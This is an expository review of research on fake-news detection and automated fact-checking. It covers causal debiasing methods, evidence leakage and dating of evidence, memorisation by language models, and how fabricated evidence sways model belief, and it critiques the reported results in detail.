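Supplying the chain helped every model, but not necessarily because the models followed the causal order. The starting evidence came with about ten irrelevant sentences, and the chain showed which sentences mattered. For a refuted claim, the chain also supported the opposite effect, which makes the answer easier to find. Human judges rated as valid only about 60% of the chains that CodeT5+ built from the starting evidence, and 58% of GPT-4's.

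Checking a causal claim also takes more than knowledge of causes. In a sample of 50 items, only 36% of the reasoning steps went from an event to its effect. The rest relied on general rules, the properties of things, or other kinds of inference.

Ahmed, Islam and Ansari (2026), in *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, gave eight language models 17 medical hypotheses to check against published research. They concluded that current models cannot be fully trusted with this task. Seventeen hypotheses are too few for precise comparisons.

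Neither Rebboud and colleagues nor Si and colleagues held out events or topics. Rebboud and colleagues also chose their threshold for similar events using results from the whole dataset. The scores from both studies therefore don't measure whether a system that checks causal claims would work as well on a new event.

### Topic as a common cause

Causal correction of bias addresses a different problem, which is that a classifier can rely on words that are common in fake news but don't make an article false. *Improving Generalizability of Fake News Detection Methods using Propensity Score Matching* (2020) gives the word "trump" as an example. Much fake news is political, so a classifier may learn that the word indicates falsehood, and it would then do worse on less political news.

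A causal graph shows this situation as arrows from causes to effects. One arrow runs from the topic to the cue, because political writers use the word more often. Another runs from the topic to the label, because political items in the dataset are more often false. The topic is a confounder, a common cause that makes the cue and the label associated even if nothing else connects them.

Let X mean that a text contains the cue, Y that the text is false, and z its topic. The ordinary probability that a text with the cue is false is

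P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z | X)

Here the sum runs over all topics, and each topic counts according to its share of the texts *with the cue*. Backdoor adjustment replaces this with its share of *all* texts:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z)

The notation do(X) means setting the cue from outside, which breaks the arrow from topic to cue. *Causal-LLaVA* (2025) explains this in work on models that combine images and text. *Topic-aware Causal Intervention for Counterfactual Detection* (2024) credits the formula to the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

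Suppose a text with a certain cue is 80% likely to be false if it is about politics and 40% likely if it is celebrity news, and that 90% of the texts with the cue are political. The raw probability that a text with the cue is false is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. If the two topics are equally common overall, the adjusted probability is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%. The raw figure is higher because most texts with the cue are about politics, where the cue is a stronger sign of falsehood.

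The adjusted figure is safer if the mix of familiar topics changes. If only 20% of future texts with the cue were political, 48% of them would be false, which is closer to the adjusted 60% than to 76%. But when the topic is known, the separate figures of 80% and 40% would be better.

The adjustment isn't guaranteed to work for an unseen topic, such as disasters. The formula averages over the topics in the training data, which don't include disasters, so the probability for disasters could be 10% or 95%. The adjustment corrects for a change in how common each topic is, but it can't predict what a cue will mean in a new topic.

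The formula also assumes that the researchers have measured every common cause. The publisher could be another common cause, since it affects both an article's style and its likely accuracy. Verhoeven and colleagues found that foreign publishers' articles were 2.91 times as easy to classify as those of US publishers, so a detector's performance can depend on the publisher's characteristics. *Deconfounded Reasoning for Multimodal Fake News Detection via Causal Intervention* (2025) tries to deal with unmeasured causes in pictures by tracing a picture's influence through the objects and scenes it shows. This avoids measuring the hidden cause, but it requires all of the picture's influence to pass through those objects and scenes.

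Wording has no causal effect on truth, since rewriting a true article in a sensational style doesn't make its claims false. If researchers could adjust for every common cause of wording and falsehood, including the writer's motives, wording would no longer help predict falsehood. A detector doesn't need a causal effect, though. Fever doesn't cause infection, but doctors use it to diagnose infection because the association is fairly stable. How well a cue transfers to new events depends on how stable its association with falsehood is.

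### Removing the influence of names

Names are risky cues because their association with falsehood can change quickly. Besides Trump, Zhu and colleagues give the examples of Hong Kong and McDonald's. Of the Weibo items that mentioned Hong Kong, 73% were fake in 2010–2017 and 27% in 2018. For McDonald's, the share rose from 54% to 100%.

Their method, ENDEF, assumes that names are connected with the label in two ways, directly and through the content of the article. It tries to remove the direct connection. During training, one branch reads the whole article and gives it a score, r_P, while another sees only the names and gives a score, r_E. Positive scores indicate fake news. The method combines them as

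combined score = 0.8 × r_P + 0.2 × r_E

and converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts both branches so that this probability matches the label, and it also trains the names branch to predict the label by itself. At test time, ENDEF drops the names branch and uses only r_P.

Suppose the names branch has learned that articles about Trump are usually true, and gives them a score of −3. To give a false article about him a 90% probability of being fake, the combined score must be 2.2, so the article branch's score, r_P, must be (2.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 3.5. To give a true article a 10% probability, r_P only has to be −2.0. Training therefore pushes the article branch to find stronger signs of falsehood in the false articles, and pushes it less to learn the usual association with the name. The names are still in the article branch's input, however, so ENDEF may not remove their influence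 completely.

Zhu and colleagues added ENDEF to five detectors, trained them on items published up to 2017 and tested them on items from 2018. BiGRU is an older type of text model, MDFEND combines several specialised networks, and BERT-Emo adds emotional features to BERT. The table gives macro F1.

| Detector | Weibo | Weibo, with ENDEF | GossipCop | GossipCop, with ENDEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU | 71.7 | 73.2 | 77.3 | 78.4 |
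| EANN, text only | 71.6 | 73.7 | 79.3 | 79.4 |
| BERT | 76.0 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 79.7 |
| MDFEND | 70.5 | 73.1 | 79.1 | 79.7 |
| BERT-Emo | 75.9 | 77.3 | 79.1 | 80.1 |

Every detector improved, by 0.1 to 2.6 points. ENDEF also randomly deleted or masked some words and names during training, and these results do not separate the effect of that from the effect of the names branch. The gains were similarly small on ten months of 2021 data from the researchers' own detection system, where only about 2% of items were fake. Macro F1 rose there by 0.6% to 2.6% relative to the original detectors.

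These tests held out later items but not whole events, so a 2018 item could concern an event that had begun in 2017. In *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events*, Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to tweets about disasters and did hold out whole events. Their task was to identify the kind of information in a tweet, such as damage or missing people, not to judge whether it was true. The extra branch took names, hashtags and numbers as input.

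On three datasets, the full method improved BERT's macro F1 by 2.1, 4.4 and 3.7 points. Randomly masking names, hashtags and numbers during training, without an extra branch, gave gains of 0.5, 2.5 and 2.2 points. Removing the extra branch from the full method lowered the score by 0.5, 1.7 and 0.4 points, so most of the improvement didn't depend on it. When the researchers trained that branch separately in a related method, macro F1 fell to between 20 and 26. They think the branch had learned useful information as well as bias. For example, a number can be specific to one disaster and still indicate that a tweet reports casualties.

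### Subtracting what an event has in common

*Evolving to the Future* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar correction to whole events. In its Twitter data, all the posts within each larger event shared a label, so a detector could label a post correctly by recognising the event, without judging the post itself.

Their method, FADE, trains one predictor on individual posts and their replies, and another on the average of all the posts in an event, which keeps mainly what those posts have in common. To classify a post, FADE subtracts a multiple of the event predictor's score from the first predictor's score.

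When tested on events held out from training, FADE reached 71.8% accuracy on Twitter15 and 77.7% on Twitter16, compared with 59.4% and 71.3% for the next-best methods. Both datasets have four roughly equally common labels (non-rumour, true rumour, false rumour and unverified rumour). FADE was much better at recognising non-rumours (F1 scores of 92 and 84) than false rumours (64 and 63).

FADE's accuracy on PHEME was 60%. Always choosing the more common label would score about 63% on the full dataset, although the held-out events may have had a different mix of labels. FADE also trained its main predictor differently from the earlier methods, so its advantage on the Twitter datasets may not come from the subtraction.

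### Correcting for how posts spread

Replies and reposts form a tree around the original post. The way this tree grows may help to identify false news, but it can also be specific to a topic. *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing* (Gong, Sinnott and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called FNDCD to correct for this topic dependence. FNDCD turns the text of each post into numbers with RoBERTa, then uses a graph neural network to combine each post's numbers with those of connected posts.

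FNDCD assumes that some training items follow a general pattern and that others reflect a particular environment, such as a US election. The items aren't labeled as one or the other, so the method estimates which are specific to an environment from how well it can predict each item's label and the links between its posts, and gives those items less weight.

For example, suppose 70% of items are expected to follow the general pattern. If an item's label and links are three times as likely under that pattern as under the alternative, the item has an 88% chance of following it. If they are only a third as likely, the chance is 44%. At test time, FNDCD treats every new item as following the general pattern.

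But an item that is hard to predict may not be biased. If a detector has learned to associate Trump with true news, a false article about him will be hard to predict. FNDCD might then give less weight to the articles that contradict this shortcut, whereas ENDEF makes its article branch learn more from them. Gong and colleagues also assume that RoBERTa's features don't depend on the environment, and acknowledge that this is a simplification. They had to set the expected share of general items in advance, and chose 70% for training on Twitter and 60% for Weibo after comparing several values.

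Neither training collection included COVID-19, and both tests used posts about it in the other language. The table gives accuracy. The earlier methods are the best in the original comparison for each test. CSDA is a previous method from the same researchers. Gong, Sinnott and colleagues (2024) tested it on the same data in *Less is More*.

| Method | English Twitter to Chinese Weibo | Chinese Weibo to English Twitter |
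|---|---|---|
| Always "fake" | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| Best earlier method | 63.1% | 62.1% |
| CSDA | 73.2% | 67.2% |
| FNDCD | 75.4% | 69.3% |

The 2025 paper reports improvements of 19.5% and 11.6%, but these are relative gains over methods that did no better than calling every post fake. FNDCD beat that baseline by 12 and 6 points, which is good evidence of transfer to a new topic and a new language. On the English tweets, however, plain RoBERTa had a higher F1 for true news (0.59 compared with 0.51).

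FNDCD's comparison table omits CSDA, which scored only about two points lower on both tests. Each test has about 400 items, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. CSDA tries to divide each tree into a "causal" part and a "biased" part, and gives *more* weight to items that its biased branch gets wrong. The two methods make different assumptions about which items are informative but perform almost equally well, so their scores are weak evidence that either has identified the true source of bias.

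The word "causal" also overstates what CSDA's training can establish. In one published example, a post about a World Health Organization statement on COVID-19 received a score below 0.001, while a comment saying that the organisation was omitting mild cases from its statistics received 0.556. The comment may be a useful clue, but the training does not check whether it is true or explains anything.

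Both methods would have much less information at the start of an event. The test trees averaged 67 posts over 10 days on Weibo and 1,015 posts over 104 days on Twitter.

### What the corrected detector relies on

After a correction weakens the influence of names or topics, a detector can use any other features that predict the label. Zhu and colleagues expected these to include writing style and emotion. They attribute ENDEF's smaller gains on GossipCop to that dataset's longer articles, which contain more such patterns and so make a detector less dependent on names. Their results don't show how much style contributed. With ENDEF, BERT-Emo scored only 0.2 points higher than BERT on Weibo and 0.4 points higher on GossipCop, but BERT can learn emotional wording by itself.

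Researchers can also correct bias in evidence-based detectors. *Out-of-distribution Evidence-aware Fake News Detection via Dual Adversarial Debiasing* (2023) discourages a detector from predicting the label from the news text alone or the evidence alone, so that it has to compare the two. It uses adversarial training, as do the methods that hide which event a post is about.

An improvement after correction therefore suggests that the original detector relied too much on names, topics or events. It is not evidence that the causal content of claims transfers, because the corrected detector may rely on style, evidence or the way posts spread. Systems that extract causal relations do examine that content, and the causal chains they extract give people a checkable reason for the verdict. But to show that this signal transfers, researchers would have to test such a system on causal claims about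 events absent from its training and tuning data.

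## Whether detectors use factual evidence, and whether it exists in time

An evidence-based detector searches for material about a claim, compares the material with the claim, and gives a verdict. For the flood post's claim about the bridges, it might find the police notice that the Ash Street bridge is open and label the claim "refuted". Many detectors use snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows with each result, instead of whole pages.

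A detector can reach a correct verdict without comparing the claim with the evidence. Researchers can test for this by removing either the claim or the evidence and checking whether the detector's score falls.

### Removing the claim

Hansen and colleagues did this with the Snopes and PolitiFact claims described earlier. As evidence, they used the snippets from the top ten Google results for each claim, excluding results from the site that had checked it. They trained each of three kinds of detector on the claims alone, on the snippets alone, and on both. The table gives macro F1 on PolitiFact, which has six labels.

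| Detector | Claim only | Snippets only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (uses word counts) | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| LSTM (an older neural network) | 0.237 | 0.295 | 0.294 |
| BERT | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.292 |

A detector that compares a claim with evidence should do much worse when it isn't given the claim. BERT did better without the claim, and the other two detectors did about as well without it as with it. The best score in the table came from a detector that wasn't given the claim.

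Hansen and colleagues use the claims "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" to explain why a detector given only search results can't be fact-checking. A search for either claim could return the same page about the planet's shape. Given only that page, the detector has to label both claims the same way, so it gets one wrong. BERT's score must have come from some difference between the pages Google returns for true claims and those it returns for false ones.

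This difference, whatever it was, transferred no better than the wording of the claims. BERT trained on Snopes snippets scored 0.321 on Snopes and 0.224 on PolitiFact, almost the same as the claim-only version described earlier. Giving a detector evidence is therefore not enough to make it transfer better.

In a follow-up also titled *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022) suspected that the difference lay partly in tone, and asked whether such models were "fact-checking" or "gut-checking". One of their examples is the claim that all Canadians have eaten at least one bear. A search for it returns respectable-looking pages that have little to do with the claim, so a detector that uses only the pages might classify the claim as true.

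To remedy this, they removed some of the style from the texts before training BERT. They then measured how much macro F1 changed when they gave BERT the claim as well as the snippets. A positive change means the claim helped.

| Preparation of the texts | Snopes | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.003 | −0.038 |
| Only nouns, verbs and adjectives kept | +0.046 | −0.022 |
| Stop words removed | +0.043 | −0.023 |
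| Paraphrased in an informal style | +0.028 | – |
| Scores for emotional intensity added | +0.038 | −0.015 |

The claim became useful on Snopes but never on PolitiFact. Adding scores for emotional intensity (the last row) helped about as much as removing style, and gave the highest macro F1 on Snopes, 0.344. This complicates the explanation, because the scores make emotion more prominent. The results support the suspicion that the tone of the evidence predicts the verdict, but they are weaker evidence that removing tone makes a detector reason.

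The wording of evidence still affected a newer detector. *Beyond Binary* (Albertson, Latifah and Chen, 2025) classified PolitiFact claims as false, somewhat true or true, with equal numbers of each. Accuracy was 60% from the claim alone and 69% with a summary of related events from the web. A language model then rewrote the summaries to change their tone but not their facts. Adding hedges such as "reportedly" raised accuracy to 75%, and removing them raised it to 72%.

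Albertson and colleagues conclude that hedging is a useful signal. But rewriting the summaries in either direction improved accuracy, and reducing them to their factual core gave the study's highest accuracy, 80%. The rewriting may just have made the summaries clearer, or the language model may have added information about these old claims from its training data.

### Comparing claims with evidence in unfamiliar subjects

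Pan and colleagues tested the comparison step separately by giving their RoBERTa models the relevant evidence. Their 11 datasets cover six domains: Wikipedia, climate, science, health, posts from a forum about COVID-19, and claims based on ordinary users' questions. Even with the best choice of training data, models scored about a fifth lower on average on a new dataset than models trained on that dataset.

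Models trained on claims that crowdworkers had written from Wikipedia sentences lost 37% of their F1 on average when tested on real-life claims. Models trained on one set of real-life claims lost 56% when tested on another. The larger loss is surprising, because real-life training claims are more like the test claims. The main reason seems to be that FEVER and the other Wikipedia datasets in this comparison are far larger than the real-life ones. When Pan and colleagues limited every dataset to 800 claims, training on real-life claims worked slightly better, although no model reached an F1 above 31.

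The length of the training evidence also mattered. Models trained on FEVER claims scored 56 on scientific claims when their training evidence was single sentences, and 28 when it was whole paragraphs. With a paragraph, the model also has to work out which sentence is relevant.

Pan and colleagues tried two ways of adapting a model to a new dataset. One was to continue training it on 150 labelled examples, 50 for each label. The other needed no new labels. A program trained on FEVER used the new dataset's evidence to generate claims that the evidence should support, refute or leave open. The table gives macro F1.

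| Training data | Climate | Science | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 examples from the new dataset | 10.8 | 33.4 | 43.6 |
| FEVER | 48.7 | 56.2 | 21.6 |
| FEVER, then the 150 examples | 51.8 | 76.4 | 40.9 |
| Machine-written claims | 51.7 | 54.6 | 69.8 |
| All training data from the new dataset | 62.5 | 54.3 | 72.1 |

Training on FEVER and then on 150 examples worked very well for science, but for health it did slightly worse than training on the 150 examples alone. Training on machine-written claims nearly closed the gap for health, even though about 30% of the claims did not match their intended label. Both methods need material from the new subject. The health dataset is also a poor guide to a new event because its evidence consists of journalists' explanations of their own verdicts.

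Much of the loss came from confusing refuted claims with claims that the evidence could not settle. When Pan and colleagues left out the unsettled claims, the model trained on FEVER sentences scored 87 on science and 58 on health.

One of these two-label tests comes close to testing transfer to a new event. FEVER dates from 2018 and RoBERTa from 2019, so neither could contain anything about COVID-19. The FEVER model still scored 64 on claims from the COVID-19 forum, while always answering "refuted" would score about 40. This suggests that the ability to recognise a contradiction partly transfers to an event that began after training. But the model received the right evidence, and the dataset's compilers had made its false claims by altering true ones, so evidence against them was sure to exist.

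### When no source contradicts the claim

There is no such guarantee for real rumours. Glockner and colleagues took the 75 refuted claims they examined from PolitiFact and Snopes, after excluding another 25 that a text-based program could not be expected to handle, such as those about manipulated images. The table gives the breakdown.

| Main way of refuting the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Evidence contradicted it directly | 20 (27%) |
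| Evidence undermined what it was based on | 35 (47%) |
| It came from an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 (19%) |
| No trustworthy evidence supported it | 5 (7%) |
| Experts rejected it | 1 (1%) |

For 49 of the claims (65%), shown in the second and third rows, the fact-checkers had to know what the claim was based on. One of these is the claim about sharks and COVID-19 vaccines described earlier. A list of the vaccines' ingredients would be useful evidence, but it doesn't mention sharks, so a search based on the words of the claim would probably miss it.

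Even a program that found the list could not refute the claim from it alone. The absence of squalene, the substance harvested from sharks, matters only if the claimant assumed that the vaccines contain it. If the claimant meant that laboratories were testing vaccines on sharks, the list would not refute the claim. Glockner and colleagues describe the problem as circular. A program that has only the text needs to identify the false assumption to show that the claim is false, but it must first establish that the claim is false to identify the assumption. Fact-checkers avoid this problem by tracing the claim to its origin.

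The same difficulty arises with news events. One false claim said a protest in the Netherlands was against COVID-19 measures, when it was against gas extraction. A report on the gas protest becomes counter-evidence only when somebody establishes that it describes the same protest as the claim, because otherwise both protests could have taken place.

A claim's wording also doesn't reveal which kind of evidence is needed to check it. The claim that 90% of rural women in Morocco are illiterate looks checkable against official statistics. But the fact-checkers found no comparable statistics, and refuted the claim because it relied on a ten-year-old document from the US aid agency.

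These proportions come from claims that two American organisations chose to check. Authorities may directly contradict rumours about closed bridges or casualty numbers more often, because they usually know the answer and have a reason to publish it.

### Evidence that comes from a fact-check

Counter-evidence is easy to find after a fact-checker publishes an article about a claim, but that article does not exist when the claim first spreads. Evidence taken from it is called leaked evidence. A detector tested with leaked evidence can copy the fact-checker's verdict, which would not be available for a new event.

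Glockner and colleagues argue that a realistic dataset should contain false claims from real life, with evidence that is unleaked and sufficient to justify the verdict. None of the 16 datasets they surveyed met all of these conditions.

| Number of datasets | Why they failed |
|---|---|
| 6 | Researchers or players of a game had invented, altered or reworded the false claims, so counter-evidence was sure to exist |
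| 2 | The evidence came from the fact-check of the claim |
| 2 | Evidence from sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers covered only parts of the claims |
| 3 | The evidence was what the fact-checkers had cited, without the reasoning that connected it to the verdict |
| 3 | Search results included leaked evidence and were otherwise insufficient |

One of the last three was MultiFC, from which Hansen and colleagues took their claims. Glockner and colleagues looked for web addresses and phrases typical of fact-checks and found them in the evidence for 69.7% of 16,244 false claims. When they checked samples by hand, 97 of 100 flagged claims did have leaked evidence, and so did 32 of 100 unflagged ones. Together these figures imply a true share of about 77%:

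0.697 × 0.97 + 0.303 × 0.32 ≈ 0.77

Leaving out the site that a claim came from had not prevented this, since other sites check the same claims or repeat the verdict.

Leaks probably explain much of what Hansen and colleagues found. Glockner and colleagues trained BERT on the same PolitiFact claims but added the titles of the search results to the snippets. The table gives accuracy.

| Input | Claims with leaked evidence | Other claims |
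|---|---|---|
| Search results only | 59.2% | 23.0% |
| Claim and search results | 59.3% | 25.9% |

With leaked evidence, providing the claim made almost no difference, presumably because the leaked text already contained both the claim and the verdict. Without leaked evidence, accuracy fell by more than half.

The 100 unflagged claims also give an idea of what a search returns for a false claim. Original sources at least partly refuted 15 of them. The search found supporting evidence for 40, but in 35 of those cases the evidence was itself misinformation. A detector that trusted its search results would have been misled more often than helped.

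### Putting dates on the evidence

Newer datasets try to solve these problems by limiting evidence to what people could have read when the claim appeared. The best known is *AVeriTeC* (2023), which according to *AMREx* (2024) contains 4,568 real claims. People split each claim into questions and answered them from web pages. The compilers wanted the evidence to be sufficient and not to come "from the future". They also recorded who made each claim so that a question could ask what the claim was based on, though the answers may not identify that basis.

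The dates were imperfect. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* found reliable publication dates for 2,232 of the answers to claims labelled true or false, and 419 of these (18.8%) came from pages published after the claim. The researchers then asked Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, to judge 2,513 claims with different evidence. The table gives its accuracy.

| Evidence given to the model | All claims | Claims with earlier evidence | Claims without it |
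|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | – | – |
| Only evidence known to predate the claim | 78.2% | 82.4% | 74.6% |
| All evidence in the dataset | 84.4% | 85.5% | 83.5% |

Evidence known to be available in time raised accuracy by only about 3 points, and the remaining evidence raised it by another 6. Some of the remaining evidence may also have been available in time, because the researchers excluded every page they couldn't date. They therefore treat the 3-point gain on claims with earlier evidence as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

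For 54% of the claims, they found no evidence that they could date to before the claim. For the same reason, this figure overstates how often nothing had been published before the claim. It is still much less encouraging than the result from Xu and colleagues, who found that evidence published by the headline date could refute nearly all the false claims about prominent world news. The difference is plausible because many claims that fact-checkers investigate concern matters no newspaper had reason to cover.

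Leakage also depends on how researchers build a dataset. In QuanTemp++, the other dataset in the study, only 4% of the evidence came after the claim, and including it did not change accuracy.

Date limits on web searches are unreliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested them using forecasting questions whose answers were already known. For 71% of 393 questions, Google returned at least one page with important information from after the chosen date, and for 41% at least one page revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. This happens partly because publishers update old pages and because old articles can appear beside links to newer ones.

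The audit also used the Brier score to measure how much these pages helped a forecasting program. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The program scored 0.24 with pages free of later information and 0.10 with pages that strongly hinted at the answer or revealed it. The program made forecasts, so the size of the effect on fact-checks may differ.

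The correct verdict on a claim can also change over time. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* reports that in May 2021 Facebook stopped removing posts that said COVID-19 was man-made, as the possibility of a laboratory leak attracted serious attention. A detector that checked the claim a year earlier should not be scored against a label from 2021.

For this reason, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tied every label to a stated date in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. They collected 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. They accepted evidence only from a list of 1,397 websites, including government and newspaper sites, and excluded two fact-checking sites. People had about nine pages to consult for each claim but could not settle 29% of the claims. The pages could date from long after the misleading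 posts, so the unsettled share would probably be higher in the first hours of an event.

Niwa and colleagues also found that language models had separate difficulty locating the right passage. The models scored lower when they had to find the relevant content in longer documents or choose between several sources. The gap between the best and worst models tripled when they had to choose the source.

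### When the model remembers the answer

Removing late evidence doesn't remove what a language model learned about an event in training. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* tested the effect of this knowledge by hiding names, places and dates in AVeriTeC claims and asking Qwen3-14B for a verdict without any evidence. The share of true claims that the model accepted fell from 42% to 13%. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because the model called nearly every claim false when these details were hidden, and 68% of the claims are false.

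Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can check a claim that an unnamed country has developed a vaccine. The researchers therefore repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017. It accepted more true claims with the names hidden. This is a weak control, since GPT-2-XL was less accurate than always answering "false" even when the names were shown. Hiding names also lowered Qwen3-14B's confidence about three times as much for true claims as for false ones, which is a better sign of memory. If the model had just become more inclined to say "false", the two changes should have been similar.

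A language model's memory can also help with the search. Some systems have a model write an imaginary document about a claim, then look for real documents that resemble it. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) compared the imaginary documents with evidence that people had chosen. In most of the tests, the documents for more than 40% of the claims contained a statement that followed from that evidence, which suggests that the model had learned the information in training. The method improved verdicts mainly for those claims. For the others, it usually did worse than an ordinary search, so it may not help with an event that is missing from the training data.

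Testing on claims newer than the model's training data avoids this problem, but such claims are scarce in existing datasets. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), a competition to verify claims that combine pictures and text, required all evidence to predate the claim. Only 22 of its test claims appeared after January 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ends.

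### Web search and curated evidence

In the largest of these tests of language models as fact-checkers, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) reported a big gain from better evidence. Their paper, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 language models, all since replaced by newer ones, on thousands of PolitiFact claims from 2007 to 2024. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels or answer that they lacked information.

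Ordinary models without evidence had a macro F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. Models trained to reason step by step were not consistently better. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but Google's models did worse with search and almost never cited a page. The best results came from a curated collection of about 24,000 summaries of PolitiFact articles. GPT-4o scored 0.90 when given the nine summaries most similar to the claim.

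DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models can reason well enough but lack the right information. Their test can't show this, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The summary of the fact-check for the claim being tested was among the first three results 96% of the time, so a model could usually answer correctly by copying the verdict. Glockner and colleagues would call this leaked evidence.

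The web searches had the same weakness. GPT-4o with search cited at least one page for 3,932 of 6,137 claims, and in 2,814 of those cases it linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. Its large gain from search therefore partly measures how well it finds a published fact-check.

This ability is useful because old rumours often return. A post that recycles the shark claim in a later epidemic, for example, would be easy to catch. But it does not help with the first version of a rumour, and DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test breaking news.

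Other researchers have tried to keep fact-checks out of the evidence. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) trained a classifier to sort texts into credible reports, unreliable ones and fact-checks, so that a detector would see only the credible ones. The classifier filters by type of text, not date, so an ordinary news report from a month after the claim could still get through. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) searched the web for evidence on PolitiFact claims and removed well-known fact-checking sites and snippets that contained words such as "debunk", which left no evidence for 667 claims.

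### Fabricated evidence

The evidence discussed so far has been real, even when it was late or incomplete. But during a new event, the people who spread a false claim may also supply false evidence for it, such as a made-up expert or a supposedly leaked report. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark called MisBelief to test how language models react to such evidence.

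The benchmark consists of 4,800 false claims based on real news articles in eight subject areas, including health, technology and sport. A third are plain falsehoods, a third mix true and false details, and a third slightly distort the original story. Each claim comes with fabricated evidence written by language models. Experts who read the evidence found 89.5% of it credible. Wan and colleagues had seven models rate each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), with and without the evidence. The table gives average scores for the slightly distorted claims.

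| Model | Claim only | With fabricated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning step by step | 2.03 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, answering directly | 2.09 | 3.36 |

Every model's ratings of the claims moved from doubt to mild belief. The average rise across all three kinds of claim was 93%, but percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1. GPT-5's average rose by nearly two points on a scale that spans four, which gives a clearer idea of the effect. Plain falsehoods were harder to support, and GPT-5's average for them rose only from 1.19 to 2.86.

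Reasoning made Qwen-turbo more likely to accept false claims. Wan and colleagues suggest that such models build on the premises they receive and prioritize consistency over their existing knowledge. This would be a drawback of relying on logic, because false claims can also be consistent.

The fabricated evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations when users asked for advice on matters that the claims touched on, such as whether to get vaccinated. Similar evidence raised belief in false claims from 16 existing datasets of real misinformation, where GPT-5's average belief score rose from 1.65 to 3.14.

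The models did not necessarily reason badly. They had to judge the claims from the text alone, and human experts found most of that text credible too. The models could not check where the evidence came from, and Glockner and colleagues found that fact-checkers rely on such checks. A model that could search the web might discover that an expert does not exist, though in the first hours of an event it might find nothing to show whether the expert exists.

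Wan and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require checking the facts: a second model reads the evidence, infers what it is meant to make the reader believe, and adds a warning before it. GPT-5's average belief in the subtly distorted claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81 with warnings from GPT-4.1, but only to 3.37 with its own warnings and 3.51 with warnings from Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4.1 may have recognised the intent more easily because it had also written the fabricated evidence.

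All three averages are still well above the 1.94 that GPT-5 gave the same claims without any evidence. Every claim in the benchmark is false, so a warning would look successful even if it made a model distrust all evidence. Honest evidence is also meant to persuade readers, so a police notice that a bridge is open could trigger the same kind of warning.

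## Style, reasoning and evidence compared on the same new events

Most experiments described so far tested one kind of signal at a time, on different datasets, so their scores are hard to compare. A few studies have tested style, reasoning and evidence on the same items, and one of them used recent news. Audits of public chatbots also give some idea of how deployed systems perform while an event is still unfolding.

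### Detectors on recent news

*Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduced RealTimeNews-25, a dataset of 1,963 real and 1,524 false news items from June 2024 to September 2025, so always answering "real" would be right 56.3% of the time. The real items come from outlets such as NBC News and BBC News. A language model made the false ones from real reports by changing names, places and dates, taking information out of context, inserting errors or altering the writing style. For example, a report that the German president would formally dismiss Chancellor Scholz in March became a report that President Macron would dismiss a Prime Minister Dupont in April.

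The table compares some of the detectors the researchers tested. EANN, BMR and MIMoE-FND use only an item's text and picture. HiSS, VeraCT Scan and DEFAME are fact-checking systems that search for evidence, and EASE is the paper's own system. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores, assuming the test set had the same share of false items as the whole dataset.

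| Detector | Accuracy, Weibo | Accuracy, RealTimeNews-25 | False items flagged | True items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EANN | 82.7% | 49.9% | 21% | 28% |
| BMR | 91.8% | 57.1% | 45% | 34% |
| MIMoE-FND | 92.8% | 50.1% | 18% | 25% |
| HiSS | – | 62.1% | 62% | 38% |
| VeraCT Scan | – | 61.2% | 60% | 38% |
| DEFAME | 83.1% | 69.8% | 93% | 48% |
| EASE | 93.3% | 75.6% | 75% | 24% |

Six detectors in the full comparison used only text and pictures. Their accuracy on the recent news ranged from 49.4% to 57.1%, although three of them had scored above 90% on Weibo. Four of the six flagged true items more often than false ones. Training EANN to ignore events did not help here.

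Style did poorly here, but the dataset was a hard test because changing a name or date barely affects the wording. Hoaxes written to attract attention would give a style-based detector more cues. Some false items in the dataset did have an altered writing style, which could have helped such a detector, but Wei and colleagues do not say how many.

The fact-checking systems did better partly because the researchers counted their "not enough information" answers as "fake". DEFAME gave that answer for 45.6% of items. By the calculation above, it labelled about 68% of items fake, so about two thirds of its "fake" verdicts were abstentions. HiSS abstained on 49.6% of items, about as many as it labelled fake in total, so it can have refuted almost none.

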